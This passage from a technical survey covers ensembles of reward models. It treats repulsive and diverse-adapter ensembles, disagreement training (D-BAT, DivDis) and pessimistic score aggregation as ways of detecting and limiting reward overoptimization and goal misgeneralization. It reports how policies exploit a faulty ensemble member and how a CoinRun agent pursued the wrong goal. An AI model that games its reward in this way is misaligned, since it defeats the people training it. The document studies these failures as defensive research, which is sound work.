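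Repulsion in predictions raised the ratio to 6.89 and 1.75. On CIFAR-10 it improved flagging by disagreement by about 2 points, but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and flagging by entropy by about 5 points. Entropy was already the better warning, so the ordinary ensemble would have made the best detector for that task. Members with different training settings but no repulsion did about as well as members that repelled each other in predictions. Stein variational gradient descent was worse than the ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-10, with 85.1% accuracy and 71.0% flagging by disagreement.

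Haußmann and colleagues compared ordinary and repulsive ensembles of ten small networks on a toy problem with two classes. Repulsion lowered the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.060 to 0.057, but scores varied by about 0.01 across ten random seeds, so the gain is well within the noise. In a separate regression test, repulsive ensembles and three other methods all gave reliable intervals within the range of the training data, but none did outside it, where a policy tends to move when it is optimized against a reward model.

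### Cheaper heads, and the choice of batch

Full repulsive ensembles take a lot of memory and compute because all the networks have to be in memory and train together. Steger and colleagues instead freeze the weights of a single trained network, the backbone, and replace its last layer with ten linear heads that repel each other. On a reward model whose backbone turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, a linear head would have only 4,097 parameters. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that such last-layer ensembles ran faster than every other uncertainty method he compared, including full ensembles.

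Steger and colleagues also traced why repulsion in predictions had often done worse than no repulsion to the batch on which the members are compared. D'Angelo and Fortuin had used training data, where the members should agree because the labels give the answer. The table shows flagging rates for heads trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested on images from three unfamiliar collections.

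| Repulsion | Places | Textures | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| In weights | 78.8 | 85.7 | 85.9 |
| In predictions on training images | 57.7 | 51.5 | 45.8 |
| In predictions on scrambled training images | 81.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| In predictions on other photographs | 82.4 | 90.4 | 94.3 |
| Five separate networks, none | 77.7 | 83.9 | 82.3 |

Repulsion on the training images ruined the signal. On house numbers, the flagging rate fell below 50%, meaning the heads disagreed more about familiar images than about unfamiliar ones. Repulsion on unlabelled photographs from another collection, TinyImageNet, beat five separate networks on all three collections. Using training images cut into patches and shuffled also helped, though hardly at all on house numbers. The heads' accuracy stayed at 80.5 to 80.6% in every version, against 83.3% for the five networks.

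Repulsion in weights again changed almost nothing. A linear head has no hidden units to reorder, so the symmetry of networks can't fully explain this result. Steger and colleagues also mention that distance is a poor measure of similarity in very high-dimensional spaces.

Their test with ambiguous images is closer to what a reward model faces, since it should distinguish outputs that divide raters from outputs unlike anything in its training data. They trained on handwritten digits, some of which could be read as either of two numbers, and checked whether ensemble members disagreed more about unfamiliar images than about the ambiguous digits. They did in 93.9% of cases for five separate networks, 96.2% for ten heads without repulsion, and 99.5% with repulsion on images from a related collection.

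The method works only to the extent that the batch resembles the inputs the model will later receive. For a reward model, those include the odd responses that a policy produces late in training, which aren't available when the reward model is trained. Steger and colleagues acknowledge that repulsion won't help if the batch lacks the relevant inputs. The choice of batch matters even more for objectives that require members to give opposite predictions on unlabelled inputs, because that is a stricter requirement than giving different ones.

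The frozen backbone also limits what repulsion can do. If it represents a good response and a bad one by the same 4,096 numbers, each head must give both responses the same score, and no repulsion between heads can produce a warning. Steger and colleagues call this feature collapse. They argue that common design and training choices for image networks reduce it, but they have no comparable results for language models.

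Most of the evidence so far that kernel repulsion works comes from outside preference learning. *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2024) applies it to regression in particle physics, and *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies it to a classifier in astronomy. D'Angelo and Fortuin, Steger and colleagues, and Haußmann and colleagues also tested classifiers and regression models. It is not yet known whether the gains would carry over to reward models, and the two methods tried on reward models work differently from kernel repulsion.

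### Diverse adapters for reward models

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, made an early attempt to train reward models to differ. Their members share a pretrained language model and differ only in their adapters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix W fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

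W + BA,

where A has r rows, B has r columns, and r is much smaller than the width of W. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so at first BA is zero and every adapter leaves the language model unchanged. Zhai and colleagues found that the disagreement of ordinary LoRA ensembles was a poor measure of uncertainty, and suspected that the members were too similar.

Their remedy stacks the A matrices of all N members into one tall matrix. If the members are identical, the stack has rank r, because the extra rows repeat directions already present. If all the rows are independent, it has rank Nr. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so they use the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Training maximizes

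Σ log σ(r̄(x, y⁺) − r̄(x, y⁻)) + λ ‖A‖_* / ‖A‖_F,

where r̄ is the average of the members' scores, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets the weight of the diversity term, which Zhai and colleagues average over several such matrices. Dividing the nuclear norm ‖A‖_* by the Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F, the square root of the sum of squared entries, prevents training from raising the term simply by making A larger. For two members with one row each, both of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are the same and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

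This is diversity in weights, so it has the weakness described above. One adapter might read the length of a response from one direction in the language model's internal state, and another from a different direction that carries the same information. Their rows would be perpendicular, but their scores would be the same. The first term also depends only on the average score, so members can disagree about training pairs that have a clear answer. If one member scores the right response 3 points higher than the wrong one and another scores it 1 point lower, the term has the same value as if both scored it 1 point higher.

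Zhai and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models on two tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, the reward models had 350 million parameters, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the preference labels and the final measure of quality. For helpful dialogue, they trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and measured quality with a separate 3-billion-parameter model. On summaries, the LoRA ensembles picked the preferred response 69.7% of the time with or without the diversity term. On dialogue, the term raised accuracy from 71.0% to 72.0%, compared with 68.5% for a single fully trained model. Zhai and colleagues give no error ranges for these figures.

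The reported calibration errors, between 0.48 and 0.52, are harder to interpret. Calibration error is usually the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A model that stated 50% confidence on every pair would have an error of only about 0.2 at this level of accuracy, so the reported figures probably use a different measure.

Zhai and colleagues' better evidence comes from training a policy. The ordinary LoRA ensemble's disagreement rose steeply until the policy reached a KL divergence of about 50 from its starting point, which made it hard to tell good outputs from those of overoptimized policies at divergences of 50 to 100. The diverse ensemble's disagreement rose more gradually over the whole range. But diversity alone did not prevent overoptimization. Quality still fell after a point when they trained the policy on the diverse ensemble's average score. It stopped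 falling only when they subtracted a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the reward, in runs with four random seeds.

On both tasks the full method also reached higher quality than training against a single, fully trained reward model. That comparison changes the number of members, the adapters, the diversity term and the penalty at once, so it can't show how much the diversity term contributed. Zhai and colleagues add that the penalty can be too heavy on good outputs that are merely unusual, and that computing the nuclear norm slows down training.

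### Holding each head near its own start

A simpler method has no interaction between members at all. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, includes ensembles of small heads on a shared language model. Each head k minimizes its ordinary preference loss plus

(λ/d) ‖θ_k − θ_k,init‖²,

where θ_k are its weights, θ_k,init their random starting values, and d the number of weights. A further term centres the scores, as Eisenstein and colleagues proposed. The framework applies the same anchor to ensembles of LoRA adapters.

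A constructed example shows why this preserves diversity. Suppose a head's score is a·(quality) + b·(length), and in every training pair the better response is ahead by the same amount in length as in quality. The data then determine only the sum a + b, say 2, and not how it is split between a and b. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, would bring every head to a = 1 and b = 1. A weak anchor instead preserves each head's initial difference between a and b. A head that started with a larger than b by 1 ends at a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, and one that started with b larger by 1 ends at a = 0.5 and b = 1.5.

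Both anchored heads give a typical response, with quality 1 and length 1, a score of 2. For a padded response with quality 0 and length 2, one gives 1 and the other 3. The heads trained with weight decay all give the padded response 2, so their agreement hides the mistake. Anchoring exposes the error as disagreement but doesn't correct it, since the anchored heads' average is also 2. The anchored heads disagree only because the data didn't determine b. If raters had preferred the longer of two equally good responses, the data would have determined b, and all the heads would have learned the same bias.

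The amount of disagreement on unfamiliar outputs depends on the starting values. If the two heads had started with differences of 2 instead of 1, the padded response would have received scores of 0 and 4 with the same training data. Developers therefore need to calibrate the spread before using it to set a threshold or penalty. The main experiments in *RewardUQ* compare complete methods, including ones without ensembles, and don't isolate the effect of the anchor. In those comparisons, the size of the language model and whether it had already been trained as a reward model mattered most.

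## Training members to disagree on unlabelled data, and the cost in accuracy

Anchoring preserves whatever differences the members' random starting weights gave them. If all the members start out leaning towards the same explanation of the labels, they will keep it, and their agreement will be weak evidence that it is right. Other methods reward members during training for disagreeing on unlabelled inputs, which pushes them towards different explanations.

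### One set of labels, two goals

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Going right had earned as much reward in training as reaching the coin, and was apparently easier to learn. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal that only coincided with the rewarded one in training.

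The reward in that experiment was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal. A reward model can make the same mistake. Suppose raters compare pairs of clips from these levels and always prefer the clip in which the agent gets the coin. A reward model that relies on the coin and one that relies on the right-hand wall will predict every label equally well. Five members with different random seeds may all rely on the wall because it is easier to learn.

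The members agree perfectly on the training clips, whether all of them have learned to respond to the wall or some have learned to respond to the coin. No measure of diversity in their predictions on those clips can therefore distinguish the two ensembles. The difference shows only on a clip where the agent stands at the wall and the coin is somewhere behind the agent.

A developer who knows about the ambiguity can remove it with more varied data. Langosco's group found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Disagreement training is meant for ambiguities that the developer hasn't noticed, but it still needs unlabelled inputs on which the two goals lead to different behavior.

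### Two losses that reward disagreement

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) train members one after another with a method called D-BAT, short for diversity-by-disagreement training. The first member, h₁, learns from the labels in the ordinary way. The second, h₂, minimizes

L(h₂) + α · A(h₁, h₂),

where L is the ordinary loss on labelled data and α is a weight. For a yes-or-no question, A adds up the following penalty over the unlabelled inputs:

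−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two members give to "yes". The expression in brackets is the chance that their answers would differ if each member said "yes" at random with its own probability. If both members give 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. It falls to 0.69 if the second member instead gives 0.5, and to 0.20 if it gives 0.1.

In the coin game, the labels force h₂ to give the same outputs as h₁ on the training clips. If h₁ relies on the wall, h₂ can lower the penalty on clips with misplaced coins only by relying on something else, and the coin is an obvious candidate. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for a toy problem with two binary features that always match in training. If the first member uses one feature and the unlabelled data include inputs where the features conflict, the second member learns the other feature.

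Their argument for the method starts from a bound on the first member's error rate. It assumes that the true rule gives the right answers on both the labelled data and the unfamiliar inputs. The true rule then fits the labels, so h₁'s error rate on unfamiliar inputs can't exceed the highest rate at which any rule that fits the labels disagrees with h₁. Training h₂ is an attempt to find the rule that disagrees most. If training did find it, and h₁ and h₂ disagree on 40 of 100 unfamiliar clips, h₁ is wrong on at most about 40 of them. The bound also fails if the labels are wrong, since the true rule would then not fit them.

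*Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), objects to asking for opposite answers. A member that reverses another's answer on every unlabelled input disagrees with it completely but relies on exactly the same features. Their method, DivDis, asks for statistically independent answers instead. It trains all members together, as heads on one shared network, with the loss

Σᵢ L(hᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

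The mutual information I measures how much one head's answers on the unlabelled inputs reveal about another's. It is zero for independent heads. If each head gives equal numbers of yes and no answers, it is log 2, or about 0.69, whether the heads always agree or always contradict each other. The last term keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix p(y), usually the mix in the labelled data. Without it, a head could become independent of the others by answering "yes" to every unlabelled input.

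### A few labels to choose between members

Neither loss determines which member has learned the right goal. Lee and colleagues therefore request labels for the inputs where the heads' predictions differ most, and keep the head that gets most of these right. They normally request 16 labels to choose between two heads, though one was enough in a test with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the coin game, labelling a single clip of the agent at the wall without the coin would also be enough. Choosing inputs at random takes more labels, because the heads agree on many of them.

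They also tried the method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. They removed every training picture in which bird and background did not match, so that the background alone predicted the label perfectly. They then measured each method's accuracy on the one of the four bird and background combinations it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Using extra labels to pick the better of two ordinary members raised accuracy only to 36.0%, so the labels were of little use unless training had produced an accurate member. With four labels, DivDis also beat two methods that retrained a model on 128 labels.

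D-BAT produced similar gains. On digits whose color predicted the label in training but not in the test, accuracy rose from 12.3% to 90.2%. The table shows three other tasks. In the first two, each image joins a digit to a second picture. Both parts predict the label in training, but only the second picture does in the test. The third task is to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital not included in the training data. All the figures are for the better of two members.

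| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

For the vehicles, most of the gain disappeared when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects pictured in several styles, D-BAT barely changed the accuracy of a single model (51.1% against 50.4%).

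Picking a member settles the choice of goal, but it also removes the warning from disagreement. Once a developer knows that the other member's goal is the wall, that member's disagreement is no longer evidence about whether the chosen member is right. To detect the next ambiguity, the developer needs new members that differ in some other way.

### The unlabelled data and the network both matter

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the misleading feature gives the right answer in the unlabelled data. D-BAT did best when the feature was never right, and DivDis did best when it was right half the time. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the proportion differed from its best one.

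In the coin game, suppose the first member detects whether the agent is at the wall, and every unlabelled clip shows the agent either at the wall without the coin or at the coin away from the wall. A second member that detects whether the agent is at the coin then disagrees with the first on every clip. D-BAT rewards this disagreement, but DivDis penalizes it because each member's answer determines the other's.

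If the two goals give the same answer on half of the clips, the member that looks for the coin is independent of the first, as DivDis requires, but D-BAT pushes it to contradict the first member even on the clips where both are right. A developer who hasn't noticed the ambiguity can't know how often the two goals agree on the unlabelled data.

Pagliardini's group point out that this training can also fail when telling unlabelled inputs from labelled ones is easier than learning a second feature. The new member can then follow the labels on the labelled inputs and contradict the first member on the unlabelled ones. For a reward model, the unlabelled outputs would ideally come from a policy late in training, and these may well have a recognizable style. A member could reverse its scores whenever it detects that style, and its disagreement would then carry no information about quality.

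Training more members did not improve accuracy. On Waterbirds with matching backgrounds, D-BAT's best member had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether the ensemble had two members or five. With DivDis, accuracy fell as the number of heads grew towards 64. Benoit and colleagues also prove that for n unlabelled inputs there can be 2n − 1 models that all fit the labels and agree pairwise on at most half of those inputs, but are each right no more than half the time. A flexible network can fit the labels in so many ways that disagreement alone seldom leads to the right one. Training reaches it only if the network already tends to learn the relevant feature.

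Using the second-best pretrained network instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, did not predict which network would be best. In one experiment, Benoit and his co-authors kept the labelled data fixed and changed only the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, a plain fully connected network trained with D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy, while ResNet-18, a common image network, reached 56.7%. With the other set, the plain network reached 55.4% and ResNet-18 reached 77.0%. A developer who chooses the network before collecting the unlabelled data therefore risks a poor match.

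### Two reward functions for the coin game

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to reward functions. The researchers first trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. They then gave their algorithm, ACE, the first 50 time steps from each of 50 levels with randomly placed coins, but no rewards. ACE produced two candidate reward functions that fitted the original rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person saw an image typical of high scores under each candidate and chose the one for reaching the coin. The researchers then trained the agent on that function in the new levels and tested it on 50,000 others.

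| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Trained on the average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| Trained on the function a person chose | 71.70% |

An agent that always moves right runs into the coin in more than half of the levels. Ordinary training improves on that agent by only 3.6 points, and training with the chosen function improves on it by 16.2. Averaging the two functions also helped, without a human having to choose between them, because the agent was then rewarded for reaching both the coin and the right-hand end of the level, and it pursued both.

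The test supports the basic idea, but it is weak evidence for the method. ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues include staff of the company that owns it. They report only one figure for each agent, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Even with the right reward function, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, probably because of limits in its skill and in the learned reward.

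### When spread lowers the ensemble's error

Choosing a single member avoids averaging a good member with a bad one. An ensemble that returns its average score can't avoid this, and whether diversity helps it depends on what happens to the members' own errors. For M members with scores fᵢ, average score f̄ and correct score y,

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)².

The squared error of the ensemble equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread around their mean. This is the relation between error and disagreement from the analysis of averaging, applied to a single output, and it holds for any set of scores. It seems to imply that more spread is always better, but that is true only if the members' own errors stay the same. Suppose the correct score is 1:

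| Members' scores | Average member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 1.3 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The second pair has sixteen times the spread of the first, but its ensemble is less accurate because spread rose by 0.15 while the members' average error rose by 0.16. If the second pair's scores had been 0.5 and 1.5, spread and average error would both have risen by 0.24, and the ensemble would still have been exactly right. Extra spread therefore doesn't reduce the ensemble's accuracy if the errors it adds cancel out. But on an unlabelled input, the training term depends only on the distance between members, so it does not keep their average on target.

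Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, apply the same decomposition to other losses, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They define diversity as the average loss of the members minus the loss of their averaged prediction. When members are confident and correct, they can differ only if at least one gets worse, and the others can't cancel its error because no probability exceeds 1. Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, and training for diversity lowers one of them to 0.60. Diversity rises from 0 to 0.03, but the average member loss rises from 0.01 to 0.26, and the ensemble's loss from 0.01 to 0.23.

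### What happened in large networks

Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, nearly all with four members, using four training terms to encourage or discourage diversity. Encouraging diversity lowered accuracy in 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference in another 29%, but it improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks fell from 71.5% to 70.2% under the strongest encouragement. Discouraging diversity left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles at least about as accurate as before.

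Their explanation for the difference is that large networks make mostly confident, correct predictions, which diversity can only damage, while small networks make more uncertain or wrong ones, which it can improve. To check this, they looked at the test images on which diversity training had increased disagreement most, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. They add that a training term that affected only the wrong predictions would amount to a perfect error detector, which nobody has.

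Members can also differ without any such training, for example because they have different architectures. Abe and co-authors formed over 1,000 ensembles from 304 trained networks, some using one architecture and some combining several architectures of similar accuracy. Among ensembles with equally good members, the mixed-architecture ensembles did slightly better. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, even though those networks made nearly the same predictions. The pattern was the same on two collections of altered or unfamiliar images.

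These results apply less directly to reward models than to AI judges. Abe and colleagues found that large regression ensembles, whose outputs have no upper limit, can benefit from training that encourages diversity, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Reward scores have no upper limit either. They are also averaged before the sigmoid turns them into probabilities, whereas the experiments averaged the probabilities, and Abe and colleagues warn that their explanation may not hold in that case. An AI judge that grades from 1 to 10 is more like a classifier because its scores have an upper limit. If one judge gives an excellent answer 6 instead of 10, no other judge can give it 14 to compensate.

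### Accuracy or a warning?

A supporter of disagreement training can reply that these tests measure how good the ensemble's predictions are, whereas a warning signal needs members that differ on unfamiliar inputs, even if their average prediction gets slightly worse. Abe's training terms also acted on labelled data, where members should agree, and kernel repulsion failed on training images for the same reason. D-BAT and DivDis train members to agree on labelled data and disagree on unlabelled data. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that methods with additional training data may be an exception to their findings.

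In one test, Pagliardini's group found that D-BAT, which trains ensemble members to disagree on unlabelled data, reduced confidence on unfamiliar images with little loss of accuracy. They trained ensembles of four models on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, with the other five classes as unlabelled data, and tested them on images from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often assigned these images to a class with more than 90% confidence, while the confidence of D-BAT ensembles was mostly below 70%. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2% for D-BAT ensembles and 92% for ordinary ones.

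Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, measured how well disagreement between members detects unfamiliar images. Their unlabelled data mix familiar and unfamiliar images. Each member trains on correctly labelled images and on the unlabelled set, where every image is given the same made-up label. The made-up label is different for each member. Networks take longer to learn a label that conflicts with similar, correctly labelled images, so the researchers stop training once the members have learned their made-up labels for the unfamiliar images but not yet for most of the familiar ones. With longer training, the members would also disagree on familiar images and raise false alarms.

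When half of the CIFAR-10 classes were treated as unfamiliar, the ensembles of Țifrea and colleagues disagreed more on an unfamiliar image than on a familiar one 89% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary ensembles. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100 (81% against 78%) and on house numbers (95% against 92%). At a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images, their method still wrongly flags 43% of the familiar ones, compared with 61% for ordinary ensembles. These conditions were favorable, since the unlabelled data included the same new classes as the test. A reward model seldom has this advantage, because it is trained before the policy's late outputs exist.

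The reply therefore holds for detecting unfamiliar inputs when the unlabelled data resemble them. A developer can also avoid some of the loss of accuracy by taking the score from ordinary members and using the diversified ones only for warnings. Detecting errors is harder, because an unfamiliar output can be good. Suppose a policy produces 100 unusual outputs, and ordinary members would score 80 correctly and all make the same mistake on the other 20. If training makes the members disagree on all 100, the ensemble flags all 20 mistakes, but also the 80 outputs it would have scored correctly. Only 20% of the flagged outputs are then errors, the same share as among unusual outputs in general, so a simple detector of unusual style would do as well. Disagreement separates the errors from the rest only if the members differ over something that is relevant to quality, as the coin and the wall are.

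## Disagreement as a penalty during training

When a developer penalizes disagreement during training, the training algorithm still receives one number per output. The effect of the penalty depends on how the developer computes that number from the ensemble members' scores.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules. For k members with scores r₁, …, r_k on an output, they are:

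- the mean, r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- the lowest score, min rᵢ
- the variance penalty, r̄ − c · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)², where c sets the price of disagreement

In a constructed example, five ensemble members give output A scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3. The mean is 1, the lowest score is −3 and the variance is 4. With c = 0.5, subtracting c times the variance from the mean gives −1. All five members score output B at 2, so it gets 2 under every rule.

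Four members correctly score a bad output C at 0, and one scores it at 5. The mean is again 1, so a policy trained on the mean gains by exploiting the one faulty member. Training on the lowest score, 0, removes that gain. The variance is again 4, so the variance penalty gives −1, as it did for A, even though the outlying score is too high on C and was the only correct one on A.

Under the variance penalty, the reward can fall when a member's score rises. If the faulty member scored C at 6 instead of 5, the mean would rise to 1.2, but the variance would rise to 5.76 and the reward would drop to −1.68. This happens whenever a member's score is more than 1/(2c) above the mean. The drop helps when the high score is a mistake, but does harm when that member is the only one to score a good output correctly.

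### One formula behind the rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single formula. They replace the score with a probability distribution p over possible scores, which for an ensemble gives each member's score equal weight. An imaginary adversary then chooses another distribution Q to make the average score low, but pays for moving away from p. The reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

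min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β)/Z, a version of p with more weight on low scores. Writing out the KL divergence between Q and Q* and multiplying by β gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The adversary therefore does best with Q*, and the reward is

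r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

For output A with β = 5, Q* raises the weight on the score of −3 from 0.20 to 0.40, which lowers the average score from 1 to about −0.02. Adding the adversary's penalty of about 0.55 gives a reward of 0.52.

With a very large β, any move away from p costs too much, and the reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, moving costs almost nothing, and the reward approaches the lowest score. The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β:

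r̃ = r̄ − V/(2β) + S/(6β²) − …,

where V is the variance and S is the average cubed deviation from the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero. What remains is the variance penalty with c = 1/(2β).

| β | A, exact formula | A, variance penalty | C, exact formula | C, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
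| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 | 0.22 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −7.00 | 0.06 | −7.00 |

The exact formula distinguishes A from C because S is −12 for A and 12 for C. At β = 0.25, the variance penalty gives both outputs a reward of −7, which is below every member's score. The penalty can lower a reward without limit because a normal distribution has no lowest value, whereas the exact formula and the minimum never go below the lowest score. Every member scores output B at 2, so its reward is 2 for every β.

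Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the higher terms. The variance is not much easier to estimate. With k members and normally distributed scores, its relative error is √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71% for five members, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1 where Coste and colleagues divide by k, which raises the variance of output A from 4 to 5. In small samples, the exact formula gives a result that is too high on average.

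Pessimism comes from a decision to guard against the worst case, and a developer has to justify that decision with evidence of how reward models actually fail. The mathematics alone doesn't justify it, because Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], by averaging over the unknown score instead of letting an adversary choose it. This formula gives output A a score of 1.32, which is above its mean.

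The choice of rule also matters less when a strong KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point. The ideal policy under such a penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β), where β is now the weight of the KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues use the same β in both places for simplicity but note that the two could differ. At β = 5, replacing the mean with the exact formula lowers the ratio of A's factor to B's only from 0.82 to 0.74. At β = 0.25, the ratio falls from 0.018 to about one in a hundred million.

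### The first experiments with language models

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in 2023 with a design like that of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in the noisy version the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. They trained ensembles of five reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. They then optimized a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against these ensembles, using either best-of-n, with up to 12,500 responses, or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps.

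In best-of-n sampling with ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules produced higher final gold scores than single reward models did on average, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The lowest score and the variance penalty led to no overoptimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy.

Percentages of a gold score are hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Win rates avoid this problem. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model scored the ensemble's output higher than a single reward model's output, after training on noisy labels. A rate of 50% means no improvement.

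| Size of members | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In best-of-n, averaging produced most of the gain, and the penalty added only 1.5 to 3.6 points. For ensemble members with 44 million parameters, the three rules gave nearly the same results, from 57.8% to 58.3%. The penalty added more in PPO, 7 to 8 points, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the PPO rates varied by about 3.5 points depending on which single model was the opponent.

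In PPO without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's lowest score as the reward or penalizing variance between scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality, and quality held up when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

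These settings are far from those the single formula would give. With a KL weight β of 0.01, c = 1/(2β) would be 50, but Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for the win rates above and found that most reasonable values worked about equally well. Hahami and colleagues suggest that choosing c freely may compensate for a badly calibrated spread. If so, a developer would have to calibrate the ensemble before using the formula to set c.

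*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends pessimistic aggregation beyond separately trained reward models by applying the lowest-score rule to direct preference optimization. Each ensemble member is a language model, and its score for a response depends on how much more probable training has made that response. The method centres each member's scores for a prompt before taking the minimum.

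*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in grid worlds when the reward shrinks as uncertainty grows. The discount combines disagreement between ensemble members with disagreement between human annotators, so the figure does not isolate the ensemble's contribution. Grid worlds are also much simpler than language.

### Whether members disagree more where they are wrong

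A penalty on disagreement can help only if the members disagree more on outputs that the ensemble overrates. Otherwise it lowers the reward for good and bad outputs alike. Coste and colleagues found that disagreement rose as the policy moved away from its starting point. When the policy was trained on the ensemble's mean reward, the variance between members nearly tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew to about 2.5 times its initial value. Zhai and colleagues also saw disagreement rise during training.

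Both results compare outputs from early in training with outputs from late in training. They don't establish that the ensemble members disagree most about the worst of the late outputs, which must be true for the penalty to guide training towards better ones. If disagreement only rises with distance from the starting model, penalizing it has much the same effect as a KL penalty.

*RewardUQ* measures more directly whether uncertainty separates right predictions from wrong ones. It puts an interval around each response's score and counts a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Suppose a reward model ranks 80 pairs correctly and 20 wrongly, and 40 of the correct predictions and 4 of the wrong ones are confident. That is 50% of the correct predictions and 20% of the wrong ones, a difference of 30 points. *RewardUQ* ranks methods by a version of this difference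 that also gives credit for accuracy.

The comparison covers four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- a single model run 20 times with different parts of its last internal representation switched off at random, a technique called dropout
- a Bayesian linear head, which calculates how uncertain its weights remain after training

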